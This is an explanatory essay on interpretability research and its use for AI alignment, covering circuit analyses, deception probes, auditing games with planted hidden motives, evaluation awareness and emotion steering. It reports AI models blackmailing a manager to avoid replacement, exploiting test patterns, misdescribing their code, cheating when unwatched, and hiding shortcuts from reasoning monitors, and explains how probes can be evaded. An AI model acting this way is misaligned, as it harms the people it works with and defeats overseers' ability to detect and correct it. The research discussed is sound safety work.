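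The transcoder may have had an advantage because it had the same design as the block, but it still did better when the researchers changed how many items it used and how it selected them. They suggest this is because it had to imitate a computation, whereas an autoencoder can succeed by rewriting the output in any convenient way.

They also trained an ordinary block of 1,024 neurons to imitate the sparse block. Each of its neurons drew most of its activity from about 150 of the sparse block's neurons. One combined the activity of a neuron that predicts body parts after "own" and another that predicts phrases about time after "upon". This shows how squeezing many features into fewer neurons can make them hard to interpret. Larger models may represent more abstract things in other ways, but the testbed is too small to show whether they do.

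### Does a circuit describe how a model does a task?

Researchers often test a circuit by removing it to see whether the model fails. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) adds two requirements. A circuit should be consistent, meaning that mostly the same parts matter across examples of a task, and specific, meaning that removing it harms its own task more than others.

The study tested five language models with roughly two to four billion parameters on six tasks, including addition, logic and science questions. For each of 1,000 examples per task, it estimated how much each part of the model contributed to the answer and kept the top 10%. A task's circuit consisted of the parts that were in the top 10% for at least half the examples. The study did this once with large components, which were attention heads and whole blocks of neurons, and once with individual neurons.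 Each model had 234 to 1,188 large components and 229,376 to 350,208 neurons.

| Parts | Consistency: median share of an example's circuit that the task's circuit covers | Specificity: extra accuracy lost when removing the task's own circuit instead of another task's |
|---|---|---|
| Large components | 88.6% | 0.7 percentage points |
| Individual neurons | 3.9% | 29.4 percentage points |

Neither kind of circuit met both requirements. The large components were mostly the same across tasks, so removing the circuit for addition harmed performance on science questions about as much as removing the circuit for science questions did. This overlap was nearly unavoidable in Gemma-2-2B, which has 234 components, so the top 10% is about 23. More than 90% of the components in its circuits were blocks of neurons, and it has only 26 such blocks, so almost any task's circuit must include most of them.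 These shared blocks may be general-purpose parts, like the adder on the microprocessor. Li and Subramani suggest that such reuse might even help a model handle new tasks.

The neuron circuits were specific to their tasks but covered little of what mattered in any one example. In Gemma-2-2B, features from sparse autoencoders behaved much as neurons did.

The results also depended on how the researchers estimated each part's contribution. For the same task, two established methods produced circuits of large components that overlapped by only 23%, meaning that 23% of the components in at least one circuit were in both. With the method used for the table, the circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 56%. A researcher who reports "the circuit" for a task should therefore say which method was used to find it and what kinds of parts it could include.

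### Thousands of explanations for one small network

Even a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each can have many explanations that pass the usual tests. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained such a network to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network was small enough for them to search all its circuits.

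First, they looked for circuits that still computed XOR perfectly with the rest of the network deleted, and found 85. They then tried to interpret each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, whose output matched the neuron's activity. The 85 circuits had 45,543 consistent interpretations in total, an average of about 536 each.

Next, they started with two algorithms for XOR and searched for neurons that could represent each algorithm's intermediate steps. To test a match, they replaced the value of a step with the value it would have for a different input, made the corresponding change in the network, and checked whether the algorithm and the network still gave the same output. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

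Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number rose from 38 to 910,000 with the first approach and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, up to about four gates. Language models are far larger and do many more tasks, so the two trends would have opposite effects on their number of explanations, and these experiments can't show which effect is stronger. In a bigger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

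The circuit test may be too easy to pass. Part of the network passes if it could compute XOR on its own, even if the whole network doesn't rely on it. If a network contained two copies of the same circuit, each copy would pass, and so would the pair together. Méloux and colleagues suggest that an explanation should also account for the parts it leaves out, which would probably eliminate many candidates. They found that choosing the smallest circuit still left more than one candidate.

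Many models fit the lobster's stomach circuit because researchers had measured only some of its properties. Here, the researchers knew every weight, so no further measurement could reveal which explanation was true. Méloux and colleagues point out that this may not matter to someone who only wants to predict or control the network, because several explanations could serve equally well. It does matter if the explanations disagree about a new input or intervention, but then a researcher can test that case and discard the explanations that fail.

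## Can these methods reveal the mechanisms that matter for AI alignment?

Researchers can rule out a wrong explanation of a network only if they know which input to try. Alignment researchers worry about a system that behaves well on every input its testers try but badly on one they didn't think of.

Alignment researchers especially want to find three kinds of mechanism. The first is a hidden objective, an aim that shapes a model's behaviour but that the model does not reveal. The second is knowing deception, in which a model represents a statement as false but makes it anyway to mislead someone. The third makes a model act differently when it represents its situation as a test. These mechanisms may be inactive on every input a researcher examines, and researchers seldom have any ground truth to check their answers against.

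Decoding "this is a test" from a model's activations would show only that the information is present. Changing that information could show that the model uses it. A researcher would still have to find out what operation the model uses it in, for example whether it makes the model abandon a harmful plan or only hide the plan.

### One input in a billion

Suppose a model does something dangerous on one input in a billion, and testers try *n* inputs at random. If *p* is the chance that a single input triggers the behaviour, the chance that the testers never see it is

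(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≈ *e*⁻ᵖⁿ

With a million tests, *pn* is 0.001 and the chance of missing the behaviour is about 99.9%. The testers would need about three billion inputs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If the released model handled a billion similar requests a day, the behaviour would occur about once a day.

Testers can improve their odds by guessing what might trigger the behaviour, though this helps only with dangers somebody has thought of. If their guesses make the trigger a thousand times more common among the test inputs, a million tests miss it only 37% of the time.

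Recording the model's activations on the same million inputs may not help either. Suppose a unit computes ReLU(*x* − 10), where *x* measures how closely the input matches the trigger. If *x* never exceeds 3 on these inputs, the unit's activation is always zero. A probe then has nothing to decode from the unit, and a sparse autoencoder trained on these recordings has no signal from which to learn a dictionary item for it. Ablating the unit on these inputs also has no effect, because its activation is already zero.

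Researchers with full access still have two ways to find such a unit. They could notice it by understanding its weights, which are there whether or not the unit is active, but nobody can yet read a large language model this way. They can also set the unit to 5 by hand and watch what the model does, without finding the input that would switch it on. However, a model has a huge number of units and combinations of units to try. Some settings would also produce activity that no real input causes, so bad behaviour seen under them might never occur in practice.

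Recordings are more promising for behaviour that depends on being in a test, because the model has to compute something during the test that identifies it as a test. Let *t* be 1 in a test and 0 in real use, and let the strength of a harmful action be ReLU(3 − 5*t*). The action is 0 in every test and 3 in real use, but *t* is active in every test. If all the recordings come from tests, *t* can't be distinguished from other constant activity, so the researcher also needs recordings from real use.

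Developers recognize that misbehaviour limited to certain situations is harder to rule out. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, writes in its *Risk Report* (2026) that its models are "very unlikely" to have severe misalignment that is pervasive but still unknown. For unknown misalignment that depends on context, the company claims only that the expected harm is low. It also acknowledges that such misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects.

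### Probes for deception need examples of deception

Training a deception probe requires activations from correctly labelled deceptive and honest statements. A case from November 2026 shows how hard the labelling can be. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, found that when Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.2 described its solutions to benchmark tasks, it sometimes gave slightly different numbers from those in its code. The differences mattered to what the solutions did, and peralice calls the descriptions lies. The code proves that the descriptions were false, but not that the model represented them as false when it wrote them. If some of these examples were careless mistakes, a probe trained on them might learn to detect mistakes rather than deception.

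Researchers can get clearer labels by telling a model to lie. But if every lie in the training data follows an instruction to mislead the user, a probe that detects the instruction will score as well as one that detects lying. To tell the two probes apart, researchers would have to test them on lies that nobody asked for, which lack reliable labels.

Harmful requests are easier to label, and probes for them have worked well. Neel Nanda, who runs the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, described one such experiment in an interview with 80,000 Hours. His team tested whether probes could recognize requests for hate speech or help with cybercrime, for example, when the user had added a jailbreak, wording designed to get past the model's refusals. The interviewer quoted a detection rate of 99.9%, which Nanda accepted as technically true but thought would impress people more than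 it should. The probe shows only that the model has registered a harmful request, not that the model intends harm.

Nanda's explanation is that the jailbreaks left the information in place but stopped it from leading to a refusal. A monitor can still use that information because it only has to raise an alarm, and probes take little enough compute to run on every request. But few people have yet tried to defeat probes, so nobody knows how well they would withstand deliberate attacks.

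Another problem is that even an accurate deception probe could raise mostly false alarms if deception is rare. Suppose a probe catches 99% of deceptive replies, wrongly flags 1% of honest ones, and one reply in 10,000 is deceptive. In a million replies, it would catch 99 of the 100 deceptive replies and raise 9,999 false alarms. Only about one alarm in a hundred would be real, and someone would need another method to identify it.

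### Audits for an objective planted on purpose

Researchers can create a ground truth by planting a goal in a model and asking others to find it. Nanda described one such exercise, led by Sam Marks at Anthropic, in which several teams examined a model trained to have a hidden goal. Only some of the teams could use sparse autoencoders. Most teams found the goal. The fastest team had a sparse autoencoder, and its member in New York finished before the others, on the Pacific coast, had started work.

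According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the interpretability tools in earlier auditing games worked by helping auditors trace the model's odd behaviour to the training data that caused it. Real training data might contain very few such clues, so Anthropic tried a new tool in a harder game. It used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a single hidden motive behind dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe and asking for tips. The auditor, an AI agent, had to name the motive without seeing the training data.

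A natural language autoencoder uses three copies of the same language model. One stays unchanged and supplies activations. A second learns to describe an activation in words, and a third learns to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards descriptions that allow an accurate reconstruction. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) reports that the reconstructions captured 60 to 80% of the variance in the activations.

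Auditors with this tool named the motive 12 to 15% of the time, while those without it succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. If ten auditors worked independently at the higher rate, there would be a 72 to 80% chance that at least one was right, but they would also produce several wrong answers. In the game, a judge who knows the planted motive can pick out the right answer, but nobody could do that in a real audit.

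A successful audit identifies what the model is aiming at, which is an answer at Marr's computational level. It doesn't show how the network represents the motive or turns it into behaviour. The researchers knew that the motive affected behaviour because they had trained the model that way, so the audit itself is evidence only that the motive is present. The audit also doesn't test the coverage problem, because a motive that shows up in dozens of habits is much easier to find than a behaviour that appears once in a billion inputs.

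The tool has also helped with problems that nobody planted. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The tool's descriptions of the model's activations suggested that it was treating the user as a native Russian speaker. This led researchers to faulty training data, in which the questions had been translated into English but the answers had not. They could check this explanation against the data, which makes it more convincing than the descriptions alone.

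The descriptions can be false. For a prompt about a rabbit and a carrot, one description mentioned a white jacket that was not in the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions usually get the theme right even when the details are wrong, and that claims repeated at several neighbouring words are more likely to be true. Researchers can check claims about the prompt by reading it, but they cannot check claims about the model's reasoning this way.

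### Does a model know when it is in a test?

Anthropic used the same descriptions to look for cases where a model suspected it was being tested but didn't write that down. In a test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while programming, 16% of the descriptions showed signs that it recognized the test. On a common programming benchmark, the descriptions showed such signs for 26% of the problems. In conversations with real users who had agreed to share their data, the figure was under 1%.

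Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot check these readings against ground truth. But they found that more realistic test inputs lowered the readings, as one would expect if the tool detects recognition of a test. This is reasonable evidence that the information is present. However, a language model writes the descriptions, and it might infer that the scene looks like a test even if the activation represents only an implausible office drama.

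The tool can also provide evidence that a model uses the information in a description. Asked to finish a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", Opus 4.6 wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". The description of its activations at the end of the first line already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description and made matching edits elsewhere. They converted both versions back into activations and pushed the model's activations in the direction from the original to the edited version. The edit worked about half the time, and the most common new endings were "mouse" and "house". The same experiment on a description of test awareness would show whether that awareness affects the model's behavior.

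Anthropic's system card for a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.2 (its published report on the model's abilities and risks), gives less direct evidence. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) explains that an investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the internal readings connected the model's awareness of the test to a specific choice it made. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32 to 36% for three earlier models.

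The scale distinguishes presence from use, since a transcript can score above 5 only if the awareness is connected to something the model does. But that connection is a judge's interpretation. cheema objects that the card gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of the awareness's effect on behaviour. Without that estimate, a reader can't tell whether the model would have behaved worse in the 43% if it had thought the situation was real.

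An input-output experiment can measure the effect of one clue at a time. peralice gave two models a task that tempted them to cheat, then added a line at the top of the prompt saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour.

| Model | Cheating without the line | Cheating with the line |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

The line had a large effect only on the newer model. peralice describes the work as very tentative, and the comparison covers one task and one sentence. Fable 5.2 might have treated the line as a hint about what the user wanted, without becoming more suspicious that it was being tested. Recordings could help separate these explanations by showing whether the line changes the same internal signals as other clues that the model is being tested.

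### Turning desperation up and down

The most direct evidence that an internal representation affects harmful behaviour comes from Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*. For each of 171 emotions, they asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to write 1,200 stories about characters who felt that emotion. To find the direction for "desperate", they averaged the model's activations over the desperate stories and subtracted the average over all the emotions. They also removed patterns that were common in emotionally neutral text.

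They then steered the model by adding a multiple of this direction to its activations:

**h**′ = **h** + α*L***e**

Here **h** is the original activation, **e** is the emotion's direction scaled to length 1, and *L* is the typical length of an activation. With α = 0.05, the push is a twentieth as long as a typical activation, and a negative α reverses its direction.

In one test, the model played an office assistant that was about to be replaced. It learned from company emails that the manager in charge of replacing it was having an affair. In another, it had to write a function that summed a list of numbers faster than was realistically possible, but it could pass by exploiting a pattern in the test lists.

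| Steering (α = 0.05 or −0.05) | Blackmailed the manager | Exploited the pattern |
|---|---|---|
| More "desperate" | 72% | 100% |
| Less "calm" | 66% | 100% |
| None | 22% | 30% |
| Less "desperate" | 0% | 0% |
| More "calm" | 0% | 0% |

This is good evidence that the model uses the desperation direction. Adding desperation shows that the direction can cause blackmail, and the fall from 22% to zero suggests that the model's ordinary activity along it contributes too. Steering towards either "happy" or "sad" made blackmail less common, so the effect does not depend simply on whether an emotion is pleasant or unpleasant. Sofroniew and colleagues stress that none of this implies that the model feels anything.

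The role of the direction is less clear. More desperation might make the model see the replacement as a greater threat or care less about the manager, and either could produce the numbers in the table. The effect also depends on the dose. A little extra anger increased blackmail, but a lot made the model reveal the affair to the whole company, which left it nothing to blackmail the manager with. Someone who tried only the large dose might have concluded that anger prevents blackmail.

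When steering towards desperation made the model exploit the pattern, its written reasoning showed no obvious sign of emotion, so a monitor that read only the text would have missed the cause. Test awareness also limited the blackmail experiment. Sofroniew and colleagues had to use an earlier version of Sonnet 4.5 because the final version recognized the scenario as a test too often to blackmail anyone. They could not measure what the final version would do if it treated the scenario as real.

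### When training hides the signal

Unlike a monkey's neurons, an artificial network can be rewarded for evading measurement, if its training penalizes whatever the researchers are monitoring. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The share of its shortcuts that the model failed to mention rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% by the end.

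Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes further figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Words related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. Someone monitoring only the reasoning would have seen a great improvement while the behaviour got worse. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer took the reasoning into account, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop. The first run was small and not part of any released model, but Google gives it as an example of why it does not penalize its models' reasoning.

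The same thing could happen to a probe. Suppose a model's activation is (1, 0) when it plans a shortcut, and a later layer adds the two numbers and takes the shortcut if the total is 1. A probe that reads the first number outputs 1. If training penalizes that output, it can shift the plan to the second number, making the activation (0, 1). The probe now outputs 0, but the total is still 1 and the model still takes the shortcut. A new probe could find the plan again, but only if the researcher still had correctly labelled examples to train it on.

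Google's figures concern written reasoning, so they don't show how readily a network would move information within its activations. Researchers can also create this pressure without training on the probe. If they discard every version of a model that the probe flags and release the first one it doesn't, they may have selected a version that the probe can't read.

### How much should anyone expect from interpretability?

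In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic co-founder Dario Amodei argues that behaviour is unreliable evidence about deception because a deceptive system would try to look honest. He compares relying on it to asking people whether they are terrorists. He wants an "MRI for AI", a scan that could find most problems in a model, including tendencies to lie or seek power. He would bet strongly on having one within five to ten years, but he thinks extremely capable AI could arrive by 2026 or 2027, so he wants companies, academics and governments to speed up the research. Anthropic aims for interpretability to detect most model problems reliably by 2027. An auditor that names a planted motive at most 15% of the time is still far from that goal, though Anthropic made the test hard on purpose.

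Nanda once hoped to explain neural networks almost completely, partly because he had found a network's algorithm for modular addition in its weights. He told 80,000 Hours that this ambition "hasn't really panned out" for language models. He argues that to show a model isn't deceptive, researchers would have to understand so much of it that the unexplained part was too small to contain any deception, and he doesn't expect that to happen. He now favours combining several imperfect tools, such as probes that take little compute for monitoring and closer investigation of suspicious incidents. He still thinks the field is worth investing in and sees a high chance that it will be moderately important.

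Amodei's own figures support Nanda's point about guarantees. Anthropic found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, but Amodei estimates that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts. That would leave about 97% of them unidentified, and a hidden objective could be among those. The two men disagree less about what to do now, since a tool that finds some problems is useful even if it can't prove there are no others.

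Some sceptics doubt that anyone can meaningfully interpret large networks. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* traces this doubt to the belief that a network's performance and its interpretability conflict, and recommends judging the field one claim at a time instead of dismissing all of it. Other critics, including Hu and colleagues, think the field is repeating neuroscience's mistakes by assuming that a system uses the information researchers can decode from it. This criticism applies to the figures for test awareness, which rest on descriptions and a judge's interpretation. It applies much less to the emotion study, where the researchers changed the representation and measured the result.

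Neuroscientists have long experience with these mistakes, and in a 2026 keynote at Cosyne, a large computational neuroscience conference, Chris Olah asked for their help. According to *What's going on in computational neuroscience nowadays?* (2026), an attendee's account based on notes, he argued that brains and language models have enough in common for neuroscientists to contribute. He also said that language models are easier to study, so researchers who can't understand them probably can't understand the brain either. He said his audience had two to three years to influence how AI turns out.

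The talk did not go over well, and the audience applauded an openly hostile question. The attendee agreed with both of Olah's arguments but was still more interested in the intelligence of worms than in AI, and thought Olah had misjudged the audience. Many scientists who wanted to study intelligent systems of any kind had already left for AI research, where there is more money, and those who remained mostly wanted to understand animals.
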